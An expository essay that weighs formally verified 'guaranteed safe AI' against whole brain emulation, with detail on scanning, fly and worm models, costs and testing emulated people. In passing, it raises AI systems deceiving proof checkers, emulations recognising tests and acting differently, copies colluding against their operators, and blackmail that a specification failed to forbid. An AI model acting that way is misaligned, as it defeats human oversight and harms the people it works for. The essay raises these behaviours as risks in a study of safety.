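Critics of guaranteed safe AI mainly object that the world model and the specification are unproved inputs. A proof that a plan is safe in the model can't show that the model matches the world.

Like a proof about self-modification, the guarantee holds only if its premises are true. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, a stricter proof can't remove that risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of such an error for a bridge from the record of earlier bridges, but there is no such record for a superintelligence. A superintelligence might also search for things the model leaves out, or discover that the model's basic terms don't describe the world (the ontology problem).

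The specification can fail even when the model is perfect. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. They use this to show how badly people protect critical systems, but it also illustrates a limit of formal proofs. Somebody could have proved that the missiles would launch only if a person entered the correct code, and the theorem would have been true even though the code was easy to guess.

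Combining proven components is a further problem. Anjana Rajan warns in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. Each proof relies on assumptions about the component's surroundings, and the other components may not satisfy them.

Supporters reply that a narrow task needs only a narrow model. Dalrymple's favourite example in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids and water systems. Its builders need to model messages and computers, but not human values. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that this field is unusually suitable because an attack made purely by sending bits through wires has to make some code behave in a way its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify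 everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, such an attack has nothing to exploit.

This reply is good where it applies, but even in cybersecurity it covers less than half of the problem. ARIA leaves out attacks that trick people, exploit wrong settings, tamper with suppliers or use physical side effects such as a chip's power consumption. It cites estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks. It also admits that a specification may be incomplete, so its projects combine proof with testing. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and proves for six weeks, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break the result. ARIA can test this way because a firewall that fails in a laboratory doesn't kill anyone.

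People want a friendly superintelligence, unlike a narrow system, to act in every field, including those that nobody has modelled. A collection of narrow systems might provide most of the benefits without a general one, but that wouldn't stop somebody from building a general one anyway. The agreement on gatekeepers was supposed to prevent this, but ARIA no longer counts on it.

### Cheaper proofs

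Finding the proof was the most expensive part of verifying seL4, and AI is getting much better at it. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a large library of formal mathematics in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. ARIA cites a 2025 test with 12,504 program specifications, in which publicly available language models had to write programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's own software fills in many steps of a proof, while Lean requires more explicit proofs. Models have improved since, so these figures are probably too low for 2026.

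These were test problems, and large systems are harder because their parts depend on one another. But AI is also starting to produce proofs about software that people use. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4 itself.

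An AI that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a simple checker, like the one for chip proofs, rejects a false proof whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to deceive somebody. If AI cut the work of writing proofs a hundredfold, the 20 person-years for seL4 would become about ten weeks of one person's time. That would weaken the old complaint that a team insisting on proof could never keep up with its competitors, but it wouldn't remove it, because the same AI would also help the competitors, who have no proofs to write.

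Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much with choosing what to prove. The zlib theorem is useful, but a program that "compresses" a file by leaving it unchanged would also satisfy it. That program is obviously useless, and a second requirement, that typical files get smaller, would rule it out. But nobody can tell when the list of requirements for "be good for people" or "cure cancer" is complete. An AI that searches for the easiest program to prove correct may well find one that meets every requirement on the list and is still disastrous.

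AI can also help here by looking for strange cases that a specification allows and showing them to people. Ammann wants tools that do this because she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs get longer. People would still have to recognise the bad cases and agree that they were bad. Her programme therefore also funds research on how groups with different interests could settle which risks are acceptable. She hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which is similar to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2004 with extrapolated volition.

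## How a brain would be copied, and how close that is

A brain emulation would need no written goal, though it might not behave well, and someone would first have to be able to make one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how that might be done. It followed a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation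 would either recall the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, so an emulation has to start from the brain itself.

### From tissue to software

Scanning comes first, and with present methods it destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 nanometres within each slice and 50 nanometres from one slice to the next. Laboratories were already doing this with small samples in 2008, but scanning a whole brain would involve much more tissue and leave less room for damage.

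The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in missing data and follows each fibre from slice to slice. It then has to find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), sort the neurons into types, and estimate numbers such as the strength of each synapse. The images don't show those numbers directly, so this step involves the most guesswork.

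Finally, a computer runs the model by updating the state of every neuron many times a second. The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, since even standing up depends on constant signals between nerves and muscles. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a detailed simulated body would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and that convincing sights, sounds and sensations would take several times as many. They expected this to be a tiny fraction of the computation needed to simulate the brain. Surroundings like those in a computer game would be enough for early tests, although a person might be miserable living in them.

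### How much detail is enough

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends mostly on how detailed the model has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail and estimated the requirements for emulating a human brain for most of them.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
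| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Amounts of neurotransmitters and other small chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Amounts of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
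| 8 | States of groups of joined proteins | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those groups are | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum states | no estimate | no estimate |

(The figure of 10¹⁸ for level 4 looks ten times too low. It assumes 10¹⁵ connections, ten calculations for each and 1,000 updates a second, which makes 10¹⁹.)

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Two hoped a coarser level would do, and two suspected early emulations would need level 8 or 9. The level required matters far more than the exact speed of computers. If supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, a million dollars would buy enough processing power for level 4 by 2019, but not for level 6 until 2044. With ordinary computers, the dates would be 2042 and 2087.

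Emulating the brain at a coarse level can work only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in a simple, summarized way. Physicists can predict a laser beam without following every atom because lasers have this property, but turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large movements without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

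Evidence is mixed on whether small errors in an emulation would change its behaviour. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. But brains are noisy, and people remain recognizably themselves despite the noise. If an emulation's errors were smaller than that noise, it would differ from the original person no more than that person might differ from one day to the next.

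### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom share Hanson's view that programmers could copy a mind by modelling its cells, without understanding how it thinks. For example, some neuroscientists suspect that neurons firing in rhythm help the brain combine separate features into one idea. If so, an accurate model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if the programmers don't know about it.

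Interviewed by Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared copying a brain to writing an emulator that makes a new computer act like an old one, so that it can run an old program nobody understands.

*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* gives reasons to expect copying a brain to be easier than designing an AI from scratch. A brain can't be simpler than one of its cells, but people's best model of intelligence could be simpler than their best model of a brain cell. That could happen only if intelligence has a simple solution that evolution missed and brain cells are too complicated to simplify. Hanson doubts both. Much of a cell's machinery keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with thinking. Researchers have already modelled the parts of the brain that first process sight and sound, and what the cells do there seems quite simple. Most cells in other organs also do something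 simple for the body. But people do a huge range of tasks, and a machine that can do all of them may have to be complicated even if each task is easy. Simple cells would also make the rest of the copying easier, because the scan could be coarser and the computer smaller.

The early stages of sight and hearing may not be typical, though. They are some of the easiest parts of the brain to model because experimenters know exactly what goes into them. Hanson's bet also looks worse than when he wrote, because engineers have since trained networks of fairly simple artificial neurons to produce a wide range of human abilities, without first finding a faithful model of a real neuron.

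A more basic objection to the comparison with old software is that nobody has an instruction manual for the neuron. Somebody who writes an emulator for an old computer knows what each of its instructions should do, and so knows that the exact voltages in the chip don't matter. To leave a protein out of a brain model, you have to know that it contributes nothing important to thinking, which is a claim about how the brain works. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, think it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain are critical. They add that a replica with some physical details wrong may behave in ways nobody intended.

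A faulty copy is also hard to spot. Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, which always fire together. C will behave the same whether the synapses from A and B have strengths of 3 and 1 or 2 and 2. A model with the wrong pair of strengths will match every recording until something makes A fire without B. Researchers can discover the mistake by stimulating A alone, but they can't do that to a brain they have already sliced up.

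Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some understanding of function, both to recognize which data are relevant and to test the result, but they expect this to fall far short of a theory of thought. Researchers could start with a very detailed model of a small animal, remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the behaviour goes wrong. These experiments would replace much of the missing theory, but they require a working emulation of at least one animal.

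### A worm with 300 neurons

The obvious animal to start with is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of its nervous system, pieced together from parts of five worms. The work took 15 years and included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electricity passes directly between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals, and as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

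Nobody has yet used these maps to build a complete simulation of a worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built a model that can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that its signals run only from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm does include that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But its developers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity looked right. As the example of A and B shows, a model's activity can look right even when its synapse strengths are wrong.

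The wiring map was never enough, because the worm's neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. Because of these chemicals, the signals often didn't follow the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

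This record counts against the claim that copying requires little understanding. But the worm may be an unusually hard case. Few of its neurons fire the sharp electrical spikes that human neurons use, it relies heavily on signals that don't pass through synapses, and its body bends so much that researchers struggle to track which neuron they are recording.

### The fruit fly

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it, or about 19 minutes per neuron, compared with 11.2 hours in an earlier fly project. In 2025 another team released the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons.

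Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report, and his colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a running model of the whole brain. It is roughly a level 4 model. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Earlier predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter determine whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

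Shiu's team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used it for all 50 million synapses. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube reaches about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae, and tested the predictions by recording, silencing and activating neurons in real flies. The results were encouraging and are probably the best evidence so far for Hanson's view that brain cells do something simple.

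However, the tests covered only two short reactions that scientists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and it has no gap junctions and no body. It treats dopamine, which can change how a circuit behaves, as an ordinary signal to fire. Such chemical effects help change a real fly's behaviour when it is hungry, lonely or recently mated, so a model without them could get the reaction to sugar right and still be wrong about most of what a fly does.

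Another team, led by Lappalainen, modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from partial wiring maps and trained the remaining parameters until the network could detect movement in film clips. Many of the model's neurons then responded as the real ones do, and this result depended strongly on having the correct wiring. This suggests that training a model on the right task, with a wiring map, can make up for many missing measurements. But the team could choose the task only because they knew the circuit detects movement, and nobody could name the corresponding task for most of a human brain.

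### A cubic millimetre of cortex

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. The largest, published in 2025, is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully proofread 104 neurons.

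Other teams have used large clusters of processors to simulate nearly as many neurons as a human brain has. Computers can therefore update that many simplified neurons, but nobody has a human wiring diagram to specify how to connect them. Memory and communication between chips are now bigger hardware problems than calculating speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One advanced chip can calculate that fast but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips that could exchange signals fast enough to keep up.

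### The size of a human wiring diagram

The finished list of connections would be large but not absurd. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes for each connection, four of which identify a neuron. But four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a human brain has 100 billion, so identifying each one takes five bytes. A simple entry would then take 12 bytes: five for the sending neuron, five for the receiving neuron, and two for the synapse's type and strength.

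With 10¹⁵ synapses, the list would take 12 petabytes, or 12,000 one-terabyte drives. Some estimates give only 10¹⁴ synapses, which would take 1.2 petabytes. In the same format, the fly's 50 million synapses take 600 megabytes, which fits on a CD. At the higher estimate, the human list is about 20 million times as long, because people have around 700,000 times as many neurons and each neuron has far more synapses.

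The images of a human brain would take up roughly 200,000 times as much space as the 12-petabyte list. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and two bytes per point would take up about 80 terabytes for a fly's brain, 1 million terabytes for a mouse's and 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes for a human's. New methods can compress such images by up to 128 times, and a project could delete each batch once the software had traced it. But if researchers then found that the list had left out something important, they would have neither the images nor the brain to go back to.

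### What the map leaves out

An electron microscope shows shapes well and chemistry badly. That determines which parts of an emulation a wiring map can supply.

| Property | What an electron-microscope map shows |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Shown, once people have corrected the tracing |
| Strength of a connection | Only indirectly, from the number and size of its synapses |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Not directly, though software can often predict it |
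| Gap junctions | Often incomplete |
| Receptors and ion channels, which determine how a cell responds | Hardly anything |
| Chemicals that act away from synapses | Not shown |
| How synapses change with experience | Not shown, because the map is a single moment |

The last row matters a great deal for copying a person. Long-term memories may largely survive in the pattern and size of the synapses, but the scan does not show the rules by which synapses change. An emulation without those rules might be able to answer questions about its past but not learn anything new. Sandberg and Bostrom require even an emulation that resembles no particular person to have a full human capacity to learn.

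Expansion microscopy could fill some of the gaps. It swells the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and preserves chemical labels that mark particular proteins. In mouse cortex it has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace densely packed neurons.

The rest would have to come from recordings of living brains, which are harder to scale up because experimenters must record activity as it happens, whereas they can store dead tissue for years before imaging it. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually, even in the worm. The record for a young zebrafish is about 80 percent, and for a mouse about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure determines activity in small animals, where they can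 measure nearly everything, and apply those rules to brains that they can only scan. This plan fits the claim that emulation needs knowledge of the parts only, but it assumes that the rules for fly or fish neurons also hold for human neurons.

### Digital twins

Some researchers train a neural network to predict a brain's activity from recordings, without mapping the brain's wiring. People often call the result a digital twin. Mineault and colleagues describe two kinds. One imitates a sensory system, such as the visual system. The other learns from both an animal's brain activity and its behaviour, then controls a virtual body.

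A 2025 project recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, once a second for two hours, while showing it moving patterns and flashes of light. A network trained on these recordings predicted activity fairly well one moment ahead but less well further ahead, especially in a situation it hadn't trained on. Training it first on two other fish didn't help. In a similar study of worms, networks trained on recordings from 284 animals could predict about 20 seconds of activity. If errors kept shrinking with more data as they had so far, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

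These twins are simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. They are useful because researchers can build them without knowing the right level of detail in advance. But like the model trained on a diary, they learn only what the brain did in the recordings, which may be a poor guide to what it would do in other circumstances. A human twin would also have very little training data, because doctors record single neurons only in patients, and only in tiny areas of the brain.

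Mineault and colleagues expect that a safety plan relying on detailed emulation alone would be many years from working and would use computers very inefficiently.

### Costs and dates

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen sharply. Adjusted for inflation, the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 each, mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. That matches the low end of a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, as reported by Asimov Press. The Trust expected imaging a mouse brain to cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and it expected human proofreading to cost $7–21 billion.

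Newer software has since cut the most important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, and Zanichelli and colleagues say this brings the cost of proofreading close to the cost of imaging. They say so about pieces of around a cubic millimetre. If it holds for a whole mouse brain, the total drops from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions. A human brain would still cost $10 trillion at $100 per neuron, so the price would have to fall another thousandfold to reach $10 billion. (Cheaper maps would also help anyone who wants to build brain-like AI, which is one argument against paying for them.)

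The key findings published with the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggest that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "a few decades" for a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly guessed in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough, which nobody yet knows.

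The young zebrafish may provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers recorded one fish's neural activity for two hours and are now mapping the same fish's wiring. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map in about a year. Modellers will then be able to build a model of the fish's brain from its wiring and compare the model's activity with the recording.

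## How predictable an emulated person would be

Suppose researchers can scan and simulate a human brain, and a computer is running a copy of a doctor named Maria. The copy remembers her childhood and talks like her. Nobody has written down a goal for it, so its makers need another way to predict how it will behave.

The main reason for optimism comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that an AI that emulates or extends a person will probably start with that person's basic values. He called such an AI a human-based system. Any other kind has to have values programmed or trained into it. Chalmers granted that human values are imperfect and that an emulation would inherit their flaws, but he thought people understand those flaws well. He expected an emulation's less basic values to change with its circumstances. Maria's copy, for example, might come to care more about the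 rights of emulations than she did, because it is one.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered two reasons an emulation might be safer than a novel AI. People might understand the emulation's abilities better, and it might inherit human motives. He didn't think either was enough to make emulation safe.

Emulation also lets developers choose whom to copy and test the emulation repeatedly from the same starting state, which no employer or voter has ever been able to do with a person. Developers can save the emulation's exact state, see how it handles a difficult decision, then restore the saved state and try a different decision.

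### Damage to motives

A damaged emulation could still work but have the wrong motives, since brain damage in people can change their motives while leaving other abilities largely intact. In one form of frontotemporal dementia, patients can lose their empathy and self-restraint while their memory is still fairly good. A copy of Maria with similar damage could pass a medical exam and describe her wedding, but no longer care what happens to her patients.

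Errors of this kind may be among the more likely ones. A wiring map probably captures memories better than it captures the chemistry behind states such as hunger and loneliness, which the modellers would have to fill in from other evidence. Maria's memories might therefore be more accurate than her motives, and her friends can easily check only the memories.

### Speed, copies and edits

A perfect copy of Maria running at normal speed would have the abilities of a human doctor, not those of a superintelligence. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why emulations might still become very powerful: faster hardware could let them think much faster, and people could copy them repeatedly. Developers might also edit them. Each change would take Maria's copy further from anything her friends have seen her do.

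If an emulation runs at 1,000 times normal speed, a person who takes a minute to answer its question keeps it waiting for almost 17 hours. It would probably spend its time with other emulations instead. It would experience a century in about five weeks, and nobody has ever observed a human character for much longer than a century. Slower computers would make changes in its character easier to follow. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that slower computers would also make the technology's impact more gradual.

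Copying creates other unfamiliar situations. A thousand copies of Maria would all remember buying her flat, and some might expect to live for only an hour. Their different experiences would then make them grow apart, much as Shores (2011) expects a replica to diverge from its original in *Misbehaving Machines*. Until they grew apart, they would understand one another better than any human colleagues can, which could make them extremely good at working together, including against the people running them.

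Copying one person also makes failures happen together. Suppose that one person in 100 would turn cruel as an emulation. If developers emulate 1,000 different people, about ten will be cruel, and the other 990 can try to stop them. If they make 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that none will be cruel and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of cruel emulations is ten either way, but if the copies are cruel, there are no other emulations to resist them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. By this reasoning, a larger starting population helps much more if it comes from many different people.

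The developers might not control the copying. Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends heavily on computer security, and expect emulation to be more destabilising if processing time is easy to steal. Anyone who stole Maria's file could run it under any conditions, including those her developers had ruled out because she behaved badly in them.

Editing an emulation is probably the most serious problem. Nobody knows how to make a brain more intelligent without also changing what it wants, because the two didn't evolve as separate parts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, worried in a 2019 interview about highly capable emulations that are not quite human (summarised in Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage.

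If it did, competition could change the population even if most emulations refused. Suppose 999 emulations keep their values and double in number every two months, while one edits itself to care only about multiplying and doubles every month. After 20 months there are about 1.02 million of the first kind and 1.05 million of the second. Maria's friends could have been completely right about her and still not have known what most emulations would be like two years later.

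Chalmers also raised the possibility that a much more intelligent Maria might reject her old values as mistakes, since on a view that goes back to Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others. He leaned toward David Hume's view that a being with any level of intelligence can have any values. If Kant was right, the change might be an improvement, but her friends couldn't have predicted it from knowing her.

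One safeguard is to keep the original file. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that emulation would allow people to preserve minds and consult them about future choices. Digital error correction would make accidental changes to the file extremely unlikely. Developers could wake the original Maria and ask her whether she approves of what her edited successor is doing. This would work well for small edits. After large ones, she might not understand what she was judging, or the successor might be able to persuade her of anything.

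### What psychology can say about power

In the 2009 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter objected that people behave peacefully because they live among rough equals. Absolute rulers are the obvious evidence of how people behave without equals, and many of them behaved terribly. But ruthless people are more likely to seek power and win it, so history probably overstates what power would do to somebody like Maria.

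Experiments avoid this problem by assigning a little power to volunteers. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive. They could take more for themselves at a cost to the group as a whole, and they did so more when they had more followers and more options. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The games were for modest sums, so extrapolating from them to control of the world would be rash, but they don't support the hope that good character is enough to prevent the abuse of power.

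Psychology supports part of the case for inherited values, because adults' personalities tend to stay fairly stable over many years. But the people psychologists have studied kept their bodies and went on living among other people much like them.

Even in ordinary life, personality traits predict a person's average conduct over many occasions much better than they predict a single decision. The psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that measures of a trait rarely have a correlation above about 0.3 with what a person does in one situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. Maria's friends mostly know her average conduct, but she may get only one opportunity to seize power, and if she takes it, how she behaves on average won't matter much.

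### Choosing whom to copy

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) compares choosing the first person to upload to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". It looks for lessons in how institutions have chosen astronauts, judges and the donors for the Human Genome Project.

Feygin and colleagues would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 to be emulated. They would exclude people with serious brain injuries, convictions for violent crime, or certain diagnoses, such as antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Project staff and their relatives could not apply either, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The remaining applicants would take personality tests, made a bit long and tedious so that anyone without a strong interest drops out. Finalists would then live with one another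 and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. If no other controls exist, Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes wrong.

This would exclude some obviously bad candidates, but the psychology behind it is thin. Feygin and colleagues use a list of ten types of human value by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They want someone who cares about achievement, stimulation and self-direction, because people with those values tend to be more satisfied with their lives. But being satisfied with your life is different from treating other people well. On the same list, "conformity" means restraining actions that are likely to upset or harm others, and they don't select for it. (They do ask for benevolence, concern for everyone's welfare and a dislike of conflict.)

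The period of living together is also a flawed test, because a selfish finalist would have a strong reason to be kind for a few months. The finalists know that researchers are watching them, and the prize, by Feygin and colleagues' account, is a form of immortality. Yudkowsky and colleagues had the same worry about an AI that imitates benevolence while it is weak.

How much a selection test helps also depends on how many people would abuse enormous power. Suppose a test rejects 90% of those people and accepts 90% of everyone else. If one person in 100 would abuse such power, about one in 900 of those who pass would abuse it. If half of all people would, the figure is one in ten. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The test's accuracy couldn't be measured either, since none of the people who took it would ever have had that kind of power.

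Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation starts as an exact replica of a person and then changes through its own experiences. They also think an immortal emulation would very probably turn malicious at some point. They offer little argument for this, but if they are right, choosing a good person to emulate would only delay it.

### Why a perfect copy can still surprise

Even if the copy is perfect and the choice was a good one, its makers still face the difficulty from the 2009 exchange, that someone can understand a program without knowing its output. Even a very simple rule can be hard to predict. One such rule starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. The rule is completely known, but nobody has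 found a general formula that gives the number of steps without working through them.

Maria's emulation follows far more complicated rules, and developers find out what it does by running it. They can do this in advance, which is an advantage over dealing with the original Maria. But if they restore the same state and give it the same inputs, it will do the same thing (unless the program includes random noise), so they learn no more from a thousand identical runs than from one. To learn more, they have to vary the situation, and they don't know which situations the emulation will face.

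If 1,000 varied and independent trials produce no disaster, the developers can be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below about 0.3% per trial, provided the trials resemble real life. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a disaster.

Early emulations would make this expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each would need the computing power of 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $20,000–80,000 an hour and run at up to about five times human speed. An hour of the emulation's experience would cost at least $4,000. At that rate, a thousand one-hour trials would cost $4 million, and three million trials would cost $12 billion. The richest AI companies could afford that, but one-hour trials wouldn't show how Maria changes over a century.

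Maria's copy might also realise that she is in a trial. She would remember volunteering for the scan, and could guess that a sudden chance to escape was a test. People who test a novel AI in a simulated world can try to keep it ignorant of human beings, so that it has less idea how to manipulate them. They can't do this with an emulation, because it has known people all its life.

### Testing someone who may be conscious

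To find out how Maria would behave if she were free, the developers would have to make her believe she was free. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, explore the consequences in a story set in 2080. A company creates an emulation called Emma by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Emma isn't a copy of any one person, but the same testing methods would apply to Maria.

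Engineers repeatedly trick Emma into thinking she has escaped, and give her fake opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. They also reset her because her work gets worse after about a century of experience, and because she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday.

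Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her, including deception, confinement, brainwashing and the destruction of many earlier Emmas. The company might plead self-defence, since an untested emulation could be a danger to everyone. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the Emmas it destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company knowingly created the danger. They compare deleting a capable Emma to assassinating innocent scientists because someone might misuse their abilities. They think developers should wait until they have worked out how to test emulations ethically, which the paper doesn't claim is impossible.

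This matters even if nobody is certain that emulations are conscious, since Bradley and Saad require only a non-negligible probability that they are. Sandberg (2016), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of even emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging how people treat them by analogy with real animals. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compared making software that can suffer to engineering human infants with mental disabilities for research. The comparison is harsh, but it fits early emulation fairly well, because the first human emulations would probably be faulty.

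Tests would be easier to defend if Maria agreed to them before the scan, and her copy would remember agreeing. It is doubtful that her agreement would bind the copy, and Feygin and colleagues raise the same question about a contract that the emulation had no part in signing. Developers could also slow down or pause an emulation instead of deleting it. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would do it better than a single central one. Competing institutions might also help ensure that every emulation has equals.

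Harsh testing also creates practical problems. If Maria's copy discovered that its makers had staged its escape and its bereavements, it would have reasons to hate them that the original Maria never had. And if the developers kept adjusting the copy until it passed every test, it would no longer be the person her friends knew, and the developers would have only the test results to rely on, as with any other trained system.

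### Acquaintance and proof

Suppose engineers want to stop a superintelligence from stealing from bank accounts. If it were built to a formal specification, they might prove that it never transfers money without a code from the account's owner. The proof would cover every situation their model allows, including some that nobody has imagined. But it wouldn't rule out the system blackmailing the owner for the code, unless somebody had thought to forbid that in the specification.

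Friends of an honest person would expect her not to steal, though they couldn't give a probability or say what she would be like after 1,000 years. They would also expect her not to blackmail anyone, even if nobody had asked them about blackmail. This is the main attraction of copying a person. If human values have hundreds of parts, a good person already has most of them, so nobody needs to write a complete list.

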